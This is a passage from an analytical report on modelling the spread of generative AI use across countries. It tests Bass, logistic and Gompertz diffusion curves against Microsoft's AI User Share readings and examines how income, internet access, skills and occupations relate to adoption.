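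Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, partly supports both kinds of model. It attributes Iowa's faster adoption than Alabama's to the profit that hybrid seed brought in each place, but it also describes farmers who doubted the new corn and needed time to be convinced. Tractors are a clearer case for threshold models. Stokey describes a study by Manuelli and Seshadri of why tractors spread slowly on American farms, which had long puzzled economists. Tractor prices fell most sharply before 1920, but tractors spread rapidly only when farm wages rose after the mid-1930s. A model of what tractors and horses cost, including the labour each needed, fits the whole transition well.

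In principle, the shape of an adoption curve can help distinguish word of mouth from threshold models. In the version of his paper published in 2009, Young showed that growth from word of mouth can't accelerate once half the population has adopted, however much people differ in how easily they catch on. The people who are easiest to persuade adopt early, so those who remain are increasingly hard to reach. In threshold models, growth can still accelerate after that point. But the test needs very good data. One of Young's examples compares two curves that look almost identical on a graph, although growth peaks just below 50% adoption in one and near 55% in the other, which is too late for word of mouth.

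### When the product keeps improving

In a pure word-of-mouth model, improving a technology increases the number of users only if it makes non-users easier to persuade, which raises q, or makes the technology useful to more people, which raises m. Mansfield's results suggest that better products spread faster. Late in the process, though, even a large rise in q adds few users, because almost all potential users have already adopted the technology.

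In a threshold model, people adopt a technology once it becomes good or cheap enough to be worthwhile for them, so adoption stops if the technology stops improving and its cost stops falling. A sudden improvement produces a sudden jump in adoption, and growth can speed up at any level of adoption. The long-run level depends on how good and how cheap the technology eventually becomes, which is hard to infer from an early S-curve.

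Expected improvements can also delay adoption. David describes firms deciding when to buy a machine whose price is falling. If the machine costs $100,000, interest is 5% and the price drops by 20% a year, waiting a year saves about $5,000 in interest and $20,000 on the price. The firm should buy now only if the machine would earn more than $25,000 a year, compared with $5,000 if the price were stable. This reason to wait is weak for a person trying a free chatbot, who loses almost nothing by starting now. It is much stronger for a company that must connect an AI system to its records and retrain its staff, since it could have to pay for that work again when a better system arrives next year.

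The explanations therefore lead to different forecasts from the same incomplete adoption curve. A forecaster who attributes adoption to word of mouth will expect growth to slow as non-users run out, while one who attributes it to thresholds will first ask how quickly the next AI models will improve.

### Extensions for comparing countries

The simplest extension lets the ceiling move. Replacing the constant m with a value m(t) that changes from year to year gives:

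dN/dt = (p + q × N/m(t)) × (m(t) − N)

A forecaster might set the ceiling, m(t), at 70% of the connected population. If internet access grew from 40% to 80% of people, the ceiling would then rise from 28% to 56%. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) fitted a flexible logistic model to the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. The model allowed for a moving ceiling, changes in the technology and farmers who stopped using it, and it fitted better than the standard version. The paper also found that advances in fertiliser affected how the wheat spread. A more flexible equation usually fits past data better, so the improved fit is less persuasive than a successful holdout test would be.

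Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey other extensions of the Bass model. One of them, the generalized Bass model, multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t) that reflects changes in price and other outside variables:

adoption rate = (p + qF) × x(t)

If falling prices keep x at 1.3, adoption proceeds 1.3 times as fast. In the worked example, the peak would arrive after 4.8 years instead of 6.2, still at 46% of the ceiling. A constant x has the same effect as larger values of p and q, so data from one country can't distinguish steady price cuts from stronger word of mouth.

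Comparisons of countries depend heavily on where a variable enters the equation. If income affects x, poorer countries follow the same path more slowly and eventually catch up, but if it affects m, they level off lower and the gap stays. Early data may fit both versions about equally well. Langrené and colleagues also describe a 1989 model by Gatignon and co-authors that estimates a separate ceiling for each country and makes p and q depend on national characteristics.

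Countries can also influence each other. One way to include this is to add a term for adoption abroad:

adoption rate in country i = pᵢ + qᵢFᵢ + rᵢⱼFⱼ

Here r measures how strongly users in country j influence people in country i. Suppose country i has a p of 0.01, and r is 0.05. If 60% of eventual adopters in country j have adopted, their influence adds 0.03, which makes the starting rate in country i four times as high. This term could easily mislead a forecaster of generative AI, because companies often release a new model in many countries on the same day, and the resulting rise everywhere would look like influence between countries.

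A model by Norton and Bass handles products that come in generations, such as successive types of memory chip. Each generation has its own launch date and brings in some new customers, while users of the old one gradually switch. For two generations, leaving aside repeat purchases, the formulas are:

users of generation 1 = m₁F(t₁) × (1 − F(t₂))

users of generation 2 = F(t₂) × (m₂ + m₁F(t₁))

The times t₁ and t₂ are measured from each generation's launch, and m₂ is the number of extra people whom only the second generation attracts. Suppose m₁ is 30% of the population, m₂ is 20%, and the second generation arrives three years after the first. With p and q as before, the new generation raises the share of people who are users in year six from 13% to 16%, and the long-run share from 30% to 50%. The switching part matters less for chatbots, because the company can replace the model behind the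 same website overnight. It is hard to know how large m₂ is for each new release.

Finally, people may stop using the product. Langrené and colleagues give a version of the Bass model with a term for this, which in its simplest form is:

dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F) − μF

The constant μ is the share of users who quit each year and return to the pool of non-users, who may start again. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, use settles at 76% of the ceiling if a tenth of users quit each year, and at 54% if a fifth do. A forecaster who fits the ordinary Bass model to counts of active users will therefore mistake the point where joining and quitting balance for the limit of potential demand. Keeping more users can raise that point a lot without attracting anyone new.

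### Assumptions that generative AI may break

The standard Bass model assumes each person adopts once, so its curve of total adopters never falls, whereas the number of active users can. Adoption may also be partial. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed on the first try. He measured acreage rather than the number of farmers, so his curves captured both adoption by more farmers and greater use by each one. Data on messages sent or time spent would capture both kinds of growth for AI.

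The standard models also assume a fixed product. ChatGPT changed so much between 2022 and 2026 that a single p and q fitted to its whole history would blend word of mouth with the effect of several new models. A forecast based on them would assume that improvements keep coming at the same pace. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, go further and argue that existing models can't capture the spread of AI, because AI advances in many fields at once and each advance helps the others. They propose a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies grow. This is a sensible way to describe linked technologies, but they built it to study broad trends in computing and investment, not the number of users in a country. Several of the extensions above already relax the assumptions they object to.

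A fixed ceiling is the assumption most likely to cause large errors. Griliches found that it suited almost all corn areas except the marginal ones, where hybrids were profitable only on the better land. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrid use had levelled off at only 30 to 60% of farmers' corn land. He expected ceilings to rise as hybrids and the corn market improved. Countries where few people have internet access, or where AI works poorly in the local language, may resemble those marginal areas, and either obstacle could shrink while adoption is still rising.

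Every extension of the Bass model adds constants to estimate. The ordinary model has three (p, q and m). Adding a quitting rate and one outside variable brings the total to five, but Microsoft's worldwide series has only four data points so far. Many combinations of the five constants would fit all four points exactly, and their ceilings could differ widely.

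## Do the classic models fit the generative AI data?

An S-curve can closely fit almost any short, rising series, so a close fit to the generative AI data is weak evidence for a model by itself. Two stricter tests are whether the model's parameters stay the same from one period to the next and whether the data give a precise estimate of the final level of adoption. So far the classic models do poorly on both, partly because there are few measurements and their dates are imprecise.

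### A Gompertz fit to the languages that models cover

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted Gompertz curves to language models, mobile phones, fixed broadband, electric vehicles and personal computers. They concluded that the other four technologies followed the usual S-curve, with its slow start, while language models grew very fast from the beginning. Their fit for language models gave b = 0.927 and c = 1.31, the timing and speed constants of the Gompertz equation. The R² was 0.866, meaning the curve accounts for 86.6% of the variation in the data.

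These figures measure how many people a model could serve, whether or not they use one. For 2020 to 2024, the researchers added up all the speakers of each language that had at least one ready-to-use conversational model. If a company released a chatbot that handled Mandarin, Hindi and Vietnamese, and no earlier model covered those languages, the total would rise by well over a billion that day, even if nobody had used the chatbot. Someone who speaks two of the covered languages counts twice.

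A steep start is almost inevitable with such a measure. Occhini and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that developers train one model in hundreds of languages at once, whereas older technologies spread from community to community. The early part of the series is also uncertain. Most of the eight models they list as sources, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, came out in 2025, after the series ends.

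The low value of b is weaker evidence than it looks. To compare series of very different lengths, the researchers replaced each date with its distance from the average date, in standard deviations. On that scale, b equals 1 when growth peaks at the average date and falls below 1 when it peaks earlier. A b of 0.927 therefore means that coverage grew fastest in about 2022, near the middle of the period. Adding four more years of flat data would have lowered b without changing anything about the start.

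With one reading a year, the fitted curve reaches less than 1% of its ceiling in 2020, about 10% in 2021, 40% in 2022, nearly 70% in 2023 and about 85% in 2024. This is an ordinary S-curve compressed into a few years, with a slow start of about one year. The R² of 0.866 is also unimpressive for data that climb to a plateau.

### Did use start slowly?

The AI User Share is a better check on the slow start because it estimates how many people use AI. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, close to the averages for past products, a Bass curve reaches 12% of its ceiling 31 months after launch. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that is the end of June 2025. By Microsoft's estimate, 15.1% of the world's working-age population was using AI by then. To match that figure, the ceiling would have to be about 125% of the working-age population, and it would have to be 490% to match the 59.4% estimated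 for the United Arab Emirates.

Generative AI therefore spread much faster than a typical consumer product at first, but more slowly later. The same Bass curve grows by 62% over the next twelve months, whatever the ceiling, while the AI User Share grew by 25% worldwide and in the United States, 23% in the UAE and 57% in South Korea. Part of the difference comes from what the figures count, since Bass's averages describe first purchases of goods that cost money, while a chatbot is free to try and easy to abandon.

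If a single S-curve describes the world's use of generative AI from the launch to the present, the slowdown means that growth has already peaked. Assuming use was near zero in November 2022, it rose by an average of 0.49 percentage points a month until mid-2025, but by only 0.31 points a month over the following year. On an S-curve, growth falls below its earlier average only after it has peaked. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so the world's ceiling would have to be below 38%, or twice the latest reading of 18.8%. A Gompertz curve grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, so the ceiling would have to be below 51%.

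Several overlapping waves of adoption, each set off by a better generation of models, may explain the data better than ceilings that low, though such ceilings are possible. South Korea's figures are hard to reconcile with a single early wave, because use there grew by an average of 0.84 points a month up to mid-2025 and by 1.23 points a month in the year after.

### Four readings and the log-odds test

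Microsoft has published four readings of AI adoption, one each for the first half of 2025, the second half of 2025, and the first and second quarters of 2026. The first two come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Nam reported the latest figures for the world, South Korea and the UAE, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the latest US figure in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

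| AI User Share | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Gains in log-odds test the logistic model better than gains in percentage points. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every month, while the gain in points varies with the level of adoption. The odds are the number of people who have adopted divided by the number who eventually will but haven't yet, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the ceiling is 100%, South Korea's first reading of 25.9% gives odds of 25.9 ÷ 74.1, or 0.35, and log-odds of −1.05.

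South Korea's log-odds of adoption did not rise at a constant rate. If each reading stands for the end of its period, they rose by 0.039 a month in the second half of 2025, 0.095 a month in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.049 a month in the second quarter. The odds therefore grew by about 4% a month, then 10%, then 5%. The other series also grew fastest in early 2026. Over the same three periods, the American log-odds rose by 0.017, 0.048 and 0.026 a month, and the UAE's by 0.032, 0.092 and 0.053.

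A Gompertz curve fits no better. The equivalent test, which takes logarithms twice, should give a constant monthly rate, but for South Korea it gives 0.022, then 0.058, then 0.032. In the Bass model, the proportion of remaining non-users who start each month should climb steadily as adoption spreads. With a 100% ceiling, the worldwide proportion rose from 0.24% a month to 0.60%, then fell to 0.41%.

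Microsoft's growth figures also imply a fifth, earlier reading. Microsoft reported that the number of users had grown since October 2024 by more than 80% in South Korea, 35% worldwide and 25% in the United States. Combined with the figures for late 2025, these growth rates imply that about 17% of working-age South Koreans, 12% of the world's working-age people and 23% of working-age Americans were using AI in October 2024. From then until June 2025, the world's log-odds rose by 0.032 a month. The successive monthly rates for the world are therefore 0.032, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.022, which alternate between fast and slow.

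No smooth curve moves like that. New models could produce such a pattern, and so could misdated readings.

### What date does each reading stand for?

The AI User Share covers a whole reporting period, which suggests that a half-year reading applies to the middle of the half-year. But Microsoft sometimes treats its readings as measurements for particular months, and its descriptions are inconsistent.

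Several labels support dating each of Microsoft's readings to the end of its period, or to the last three months of it. In a press release about Switzerland, Microsoft (2026) labelled the world's 16.3% "Q4 2025", although the main reports give it for the second half of the year. Microsoft also measured the American gain of three points "from the end of 2025". Its first-quarter report compared countries with "June 2025" in the text and with the first half of 2025 on the chart beside it. The map of second-quarter figures that MediaPost published has "June 2026" in its file name.

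Some of Microsoft's statements do not match its published data. It wrote that South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th place "in just three months", although the two rankings nominally cover successive half-years. It also described Japan's 3.4-point rise over the first quarter of 2026 as more than three times the global average. That implies a global rise of at most 1.1 points, but the published figures rise by 1.5. Some of that rise may have come before the quarter began, or the comparison may be a mistake.

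The spacing of the dates affects the log-odds test because the test divides each rise by the number of months it took. The table gives the monthly rises in order for three sets of dates, assuming a 100% ceiling.

| Dating | Months between readings | World | South Korea | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each period | 6, 3, 3 | 0.015, 0.035, 0.022 | 0.039, 0.095, 0.049 | 0.032, 0.092, 0.053 | 0.017, 0.048, 0.026 |
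| Middle of each period | 6, 4.5, 3 | 0.015, 0.024, 0.022 | 0.039, 0.064, 0.049 | 0.032, 0.061, 0.053 | 0.017, 0.032, 0.026 |
| Every three months | 3, 3, 3 | 0.030, 0.035, 0.022 | 0.079, 0.095, 0.049 | 0.065, 0.092, 0.053 | 0.034, 0.048, 0.026 |

With mid-period dates, the burst in early 2026 shrinks by a third, and the world's last two figures are almost equal. With readings three months apart, growth is fairly steady and then drops in the spring of 2026. These rows could therefore be read as showing a surge, a mild acceleration or a slowdown over the same year.

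Some choices of date for the half-year readings make the logistic model fit perfectly. If the two quarterly readings are dated to the middle of their quarters, the world's path is exactly logistic when the first half-year reading is dated about 21 May 2025 and the second about 22 September. Both dates fall inside the half-years that Microsoft names. The UAE would need 17 May and 7 September, and the United States 4 May and 30 August, so a single pair of dates would nearly suit all three. South Korea would need earlier dates, 27 March and 21 August.

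A comparison between two countries doesn't depend on the dates of the readings. If both countries follow logistic curves, the log-odds in one rise by a fixed multiple of the rise in the other between any two readings, however long the gap. The UAE's rise was 1.93 times the American one between the first two readings, 1.93 times between the next two and 2.02 times between the last two. Because this ratio is nearly constant, whatever sped up or slowed down the figures seems to have affected both countries alike. An error in the dates would do this, as would a new model released everywhere on the same day.

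South Korea's rise was 2.35 times the US rise, then 1.99 times, then 1.89 times. Microsoft rounds its readings to a tenth of a point, but rounding can't account for the drop from 2.35 to 1.99. South Korea had its own burst of growth in the second half of 2025, which a logistic model with a fixed speed can't fit, whatever the dates.

### The ceiling problem

All the log-odds above assume that everyone aged 15 to 64 will eventually use AI. With a lower ceiling, the same gain uses up more of the remaining room, which changes the results. If South Korea's ceiling is 50%, its log-odds rose by 0.065 a month, then 0.132, then 0.136, using mid-period dates, and the slowdown in the spring of 2026 disappears.

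Four readings aren't enough to determine which ceiling is right. The table shows two logistic curves for the United States, one with a ceiling of 45% and the other with a ceiling of 90%. Both pass exactly through the first and last readings, which the table places at the end of June 2025 and the end of June 2026.

| Date | Ceiling of 45% | Ceiling of 90% | Microsoft's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
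| December 2025 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| March 2026 | 31.5% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| June 2026 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| June 2027 | 37.9% | 40.3% | |
| June 2028 | 41.1% | 47.9% | |
| June 2030 | 43.9% | 62.2% | |

The two curves stay within about a quarter of a percentage point of each other during the observed year, but by mid-2030 they are 18 points apart. By then, one curve has US AI use levelled off below half the working-age population, while the other has it at three in five and still rising. The December reading doesn't show which curve is better, because it is 1.5 points below one and 1.3 points below the other, so either its date is wrong or neither curve is right.

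The choice of equation matters less here than the choice of ceiling. A Gompertz curve through the same two points, also with a 90% ceiling, reaches 58% in mid-2030, about four percentage points below the logistic curve. A straight line reaches 60% by then and fits the year of observed data about as well as the S-curves.

The two logistic curves, extended backwards, imply that 9% or 13% of working-age Americans were already using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out, which can't be true. Curves that fit the past year well can therefore be badly wrong about the first three years, so there is little reason to trust them for the next four.

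The UAE's adoption ceiling must be above 73.3%, but other countries may have different ceilings if they differ from the UAE in wealth, internet access or how well AI works in their languages. Using the UAE figure as a guide to what they will reach assumes that they differ only in how far adoption has progressed.

### Why early fits put the ceiling too low

A forecaster could estimate the ceiling from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Three equally spaced readings determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, so Microsoft's last three readings are enough if each is treated as the value at the end of its period. The resulting curves pass exactly through all three points.

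| | Latest reading | Ceiling with end-of-period dates | Ceiling with mid-period dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 18.8% | 20.4% | 35% |
| South Korea | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51% |
| UAE | 73.3% | 76.2% | 84% |
| United States | 33.0% | 34.8% | 41% |

With end-of-period dates, every ceiling is within three points of the latest reading. This is probably because all four series grew quickly in one quarter and more slowly in the next, and the equation can fit slower growth only by putting the ceiling nearby. If the ceilings were right, generative AI would have nearly finished spreading everywhere, from a rich Gulf state at 73% to the world as a whole at 19%, and it would be a strange coincidence for places at such different levels to stop growing at the same time.

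With mid-period dates, the same three readings give a world ceiling of 35%. A shift of a few weeks in the assumed dates nearly doubles the estimate. A forecaster using end-of-period dates in May 2026, before the second-quarter figure came out, could not have fitted a logistic curve with any ceiling, because the world's first three readings accelerate too sharply.

Marketing researchers know this pattern well. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien noted in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) that when a Bass model's ceiling is estimated from the data, the estimate often lands close to the number of adopters in the last period. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later data step by step. On average, each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, lowered q by about 10% and raised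 p by about 15%. Sound estimates would have become more precise with more data, without shifting steadily in one direction.

The drift seen in those twelve products can occur even when the Bass model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial data that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise, and found the same drift when they fitted the model to them. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, had fewer points or stopped further below the true ceiling.

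Several combinations of constants produce almost the same early curve. Until growth begins to slow, a high ceiling with weak word of mouth looks much like a low ceiling with strong word of mouth. Noise can therefore shift the estimate in either direction, but on average the estimate shifts towards the low ceiling.

All three conditions apply to generative AI. The readings are few, their dates are uncertain, and in most countries use is probably far below its eventual level. If the bias were the same size as in the simulations, a country with a true ceiling of 60% would appear to have one of 48%, and its forecast would rise too fast at first and then level off too early. In a 2026 study of solar power, a Bass model fitted at an early stage of adoption missed by 47%.

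### What a fair test would need

More frequent readings would help most, and Microsoft appears to have them already. It has published a chart of AI use in Japan and the world as three-month averages, running from December 2024 to March 2026. Similar monthly figures for every country would give a forecaster about sixteen points up to March 2026, compared with three from the published reports. They would also settle the dating problem, since each point would have its own date. However, neighbouring averages share two months of data, so the sixteen points would contain less information than sixteen independent readings.

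Usage data can't yet show whether an adoption ceiling of 45% or 90% is more plausible for the United States. A survey could help by asking people who don't use AI whether they have tried it and given up, see no use for it, or have no suitable device. The answers would not give an exact ceiling, because people change their minds as products improve.

A fair test would also compare a Bass model with a simpler forecast, such as a straight line or a constant percentage growth rate. If the simpler forecast predicts later readings as well, the Bass model's extra constants have not improved the forecast. The comparison must use readings left out of the fit, because extra constants usually improve the fit to past data even when they don't improve the forecast. It should also use only countries with their own estimates, not those to which Microsoft assigns a regional average.

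For the United States, the wait would be fairly short. At the end of 2026, the curves with ceilings of 45% and 90% will be 0.9 points apart, which is less than the gap between either curve and the December 2025 reading. By the end of 2027 they will be 4.4 points apart, about three times that gap, and Microsoft's readings could begin to rule one of them out.

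## How much do income and infrastructure explain?

Four measurements are too few to determine the ceiling on a country's AI use, so a forecaster might try to predict it from something already known about the country, most obviously its income. People in rich countries use generative AI far more than people in poor ones, but usage can still differ by more than 20 percentage points between countries with almost the same income.

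### Income

Misra and colleagues ranked countries by GDP per head and by AI User Share and found a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Murugan and colleagues ran regressions on data from 106 countries for the first quarter of 2026. They found that doubling income per head goes with an AI User Share 5.6 percentage points higher, and that income alone accounts for 60% of the variation.

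Part of this link between income and AI use arises because Microsoft scales each country's figure by the number of computers there. A poor country therefore gets a lower share even if its computer owners use AI as much as computer owners elsewhere. The link is still real, because it is stronger in company logs without this scaling. In those logs, income accounts for 84% of the variation in Claude use per person and 87% of the variation in countries' rank by ChatGPT messages per person.

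Income matters less among rich countries. Misra and colleagues found that most of them, apart from the UAE and Singapore, had shares between 25% and 45%, and suggested that this range might be a ceiling under current conditions. The ceiling has not held so far, as the whole range has moved up. Norway's share, the third highest, rose from 45.3% in the first half of 2025 to 48.6% in the first quarter of 2026, and the share of the country in 25th place rose from 25.9% to 30.2%.

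Within the band, income is a poor predictor of the level of use or its growth. Japan, Kuwait, Spain and South Korea had a GDP per head between $33,100 and $33,800, but their shares in the first half of 2025 were 16.7%, 17.7%, 39.7% and 25.9% respectively. Denmark's income per head is three times Poland's, but the two countries began with nearly equal shares, 26.6% and 26.4%, and both had gained 4.6 points by early 2026.

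Below the band, income matters much more. Microsoft reports that the gap in use widens sharply where GDP per head is under $20,000. No country below that level had a share above 25.4% in the 2025 table.

### Electricity, internet access and skills

Misra and colleagues describe AI use as the last stage of a funnel. A person needs electricity to get online, internet access to learn basic digital skills, and those skills to make much use of AI. Microsoft gave figures for each stage in its report on the first quarter of 2026.

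| Stage | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About 30% of connected people use AI in the North and 23% in the South (the last row divided by the second). If the South had the North's internet access and its connected people kept using AI at today's rate, its share of people using AI would be 21.1%. That would close 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap, so access alone accounts for a little under half of it.

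The added effect of skills is harder to estimate because Microsoft's chart doesn't make clear what its skills row measures. The chart treats the row as a share of the whole population, in which case matching the North in skills as well would raise the South only slightly, to 22.4%. But the chart's source note describes the figure as internet users with basic information and data skills. If the row is a share of internet users, then 63% of people in the North and 32% in the South have the skills, and AI use among skilled people is higher in the South (49%) than in the North (44%). Access and skills would then explain the entire gap. The stages also cover different people, since the AI figure is for ages 15 to 64 and the others are for everyone.

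### Would people use AI if they were online?

The most optimistic evidence about poorer countries comes from Misra and colleagues' analysis of people with internet access. Of the 111 countries with their own AI estimates, they examined the 15 with the least internet access, where between 27% and 61% of people were connected. On average, 9% of working-age people in these 15 countries used AI, against 17% in the wider set. They then divided each country's share of AI users by its rate of internet access, which put AI use among connected people at 23% in the 15 countries and 20% elsewhere. Zambia's figure rose from 12% to 34%, and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%. Misra and colleagues concluded that the main barrier in these countries is access, not a lack of demand.

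The three-point lead comes mostly from Zambia and Pakistan. The other 13 countries average about 21%, almost the same as everywhere else. Countries such as Thailand and Russia also pull down the average for everywhere else, because only 8% to 10% of connected people there use AI, compared with 28% in Germany and 45% in France.

Dividing AI User Share by the rate of internet access tends to exaggerate use where few people are online. The paper does not use internet access to calculate AI User Share, so a low rate of access raises the result without any evidence that connected people use AI more. The exaggeration is worst for countries such as Burundi that have only a regional estimate, but Misra and colleagues excluded those countries from their 15.

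The age ranges also distort the result, because the AI figure covers people aged 15 to 64 while the access figure covers people of all ages. Suppose 30% of a country's residents are online, but 45% of its working-age adults are, because few small children use the internet. If 10% of working-age adults use AI, dividing by 30% gives 33% of connected people, but the true share of connected working-age adults is 22%. The error is largest in countries with many children, which are mostly poor.

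Misra and colleagues checked their result against Google searches for "ChatGPT", which were unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. The searches support their result for Pakistan but count against it for Sri Lanka, where they estimate that only 12% of connected people use AI, well below the average.

Even if the 23% is right, people who get online later may behave differently, as the paper acknowledges. About 34% of Zambians are online. If the rest connected and used AI at the same rate as those already online, the country's usage share would rise from 12% to 34%. At half that rate, the share would reach 23%, and at a fifth, 16%.

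The World Bank's traffic data suggest that early users in poor countries are unusual. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT users made about eight visits a month in both high-income and middle-income countries, but more than 12 in low-income countries, where they also stayed longer. One explanation they offer is that the few people who get past the barriers of cost, connection and awareness are highly motivated students, freelancers and professionals. If so, their behaviour is a poor guide to what other people in those countries will do.

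As the comparison of counting methods showed, the same data give much lower use among connected people in poorer countries, so the two sources give different estimates of unmet demand there. Both indicate that infrastructure matters. Liu and colleagues compared about 150 countries by the number of ChatGPT users they added per head between April 2024 and April 2025. Internet access 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 32% more new users per head, and twice the GDP per head with about 53% more, each with the other held constant. Broadband speed made no measurable difference, perhaps because a text chatbot needs little bandwidth.

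### The jobs people do

Income could matter because it pays for devices and connections, or because rich countries have more jobs that involve writing and analysis. Murugan and colleagues tested the role of jobs with their exposure score, which estimates how much AI could speed up a country's work. They averaged scores for 40 occupation groups, weighting each by its share of the country's employment. Most of the variation in the score comes from differences in the share of office and professional jobs, which is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

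The score alone predicts adoption well, but income predicts it about as well. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption between countries that each model explains (R²).

| Measure of AI use | Countries | Job exposure | Office-job share | Income | Office jobs and income | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per person | 114 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT rank | 88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
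| AI User Share | 106 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Once a model includes income and the share of office jobs, the exposure score adds almost no explanatory power. A forecaster can ignore it and use income, which is available for more countries. The table cannot show which of the three causes people to use AI, because countries usually gain office jobs as they get richer. Even the best model leaves a third of the variation in Microsoft's measure unexplained.

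*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them held in the first half of 2024, to examine how generative AI use varies with occupation. About 12% of workers used it at work, from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the fifth of workers whose occupations were least exposed to AI to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

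Exposed workers did not take up AI equally everywhere. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used it. Henseke measured how steeply AI use rose with exposure in each country. The best predictor of this slope was the share of workers who use a computer almost all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. After allowing for computer use, the slope's correlation with GDP per worker was only 0.04, compared with 0.49 for the share of workers who had received training in the past year and 0.41 for how much abstract thinking the average job required.

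Henseke's conclusion that the differences within Europe are about digital intensity and not wealth goes a little too far, because income may affect AI use through computers. Rich countries can afford more computers for their workers, and a comparison that holds computer use constant removes that effect. The result does suggest that money does little for AI use at work unless it changes how people work. It is based on 35 countries and a question about use at work only, so it doesn't cover people who first try a chatbot at home.

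### An earlier start, a faster climb or a higher ceiling?

Income could give rich countries an earlier start on the same curve, a faster climb or a higher ceiling, which correspond to the constants a, b and K in the logistic equation. Poorer countries would eventually catch up in the first two cases but not in the third.

Microsoft's series for the Global North and South offers a test. The second-quarter figures are from Nam.

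| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% |

Microsoft describes generative AI use as growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in late 2025, and more than twice as fast in early 2026, measured in percentage points. Relative to starting levels, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the gap in points widened mostly because the North started from a higher level.

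Nearly equal percentage growth is still evidence against the idea that the South merely started later. On a logistic, Gompertz or Bass curve, percentage growth falls as adoption rises. If both groups were on the same curve, the South should be growing faster in percentage terms because it is further behind, but it is growing slightly more slowly. With the North's speed and a shared ceiling of 100%, the South would have reached 17.0% by the second quarter of 2026, not 16.2%. Flaws in Microsoft's estimates of phone use could produce a difference that small.

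The World Bank's data show the same pattern much more clearly. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the share of internet users who used ChatGPT grew by 41% in high-income countries, from 17.3% to 24.3%. It grew by 38% in upper-middle-income countries, from 4.2% to 5.8%, and by only 19% in lower-middle-income countries, from 3.9% to 4.7%. If the middle-income countries were following the same curve from a later start, they should have grown much faster. Only the low-income countries did, with growth of 161%, but they had just 0.7 million users in total by April 2025. A later start may therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

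The North–South series fits either faster adoption in the North or a higher ceiling on adoption there. If everyone will eventually use AI, the log-odds of adoption are rising about 24% faster in the North. If adoption is rising equally fast in both groups and the North's ceiling is 100%, the South's must be about 47%. Projected from mid-2026, the first explanation puts adoption in the South at 34% in mid-2030 and the second puts it at 30%, which is too close to tell apart with data this rough. By 2035 the projections are 64% and 42%.

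Internet access explains some of the North's advantage in speed, which falls from 24% to 18% if adoption in each group is capped at the share of people online (90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South). These caps would rise as more people got online. The rest of the advantage must have other causes, such as skills, cost, the kinds of jobs people do, or how well AI handles their languages. Microsoft finds lower use where low-resource languages dominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

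### The countries that do not fit

Some of the exceptions look smaller in other data. Misra and colleagues list Denmark as a rich country with unexpectedly low use, at 27%. In the World Bank's data, about half of Danish internet users visited ChatGPT in April 2025, which puts Denmark in the top five. Microsoft pulls its estimates towards the world average where few people share their usage records, as in parts of Europe, which may be why Denmark does not stand out in its ranking.

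In Jordan, 25.4% of people used generative AI, about twice the share in Egypt (12.5%) and Tunisia (12.3%). All three countries have similar incomes, with Jordan's GDP at about $4,500 per head, and almost the same exposure score. Internet access accounts for roughly a third of Jordan's lead, as about 93% of its people are online, compared with 73% in the other two. Even among people who are online, the share using generative AI is 27% in Jordan and 17% in Egypt and Tunisia.

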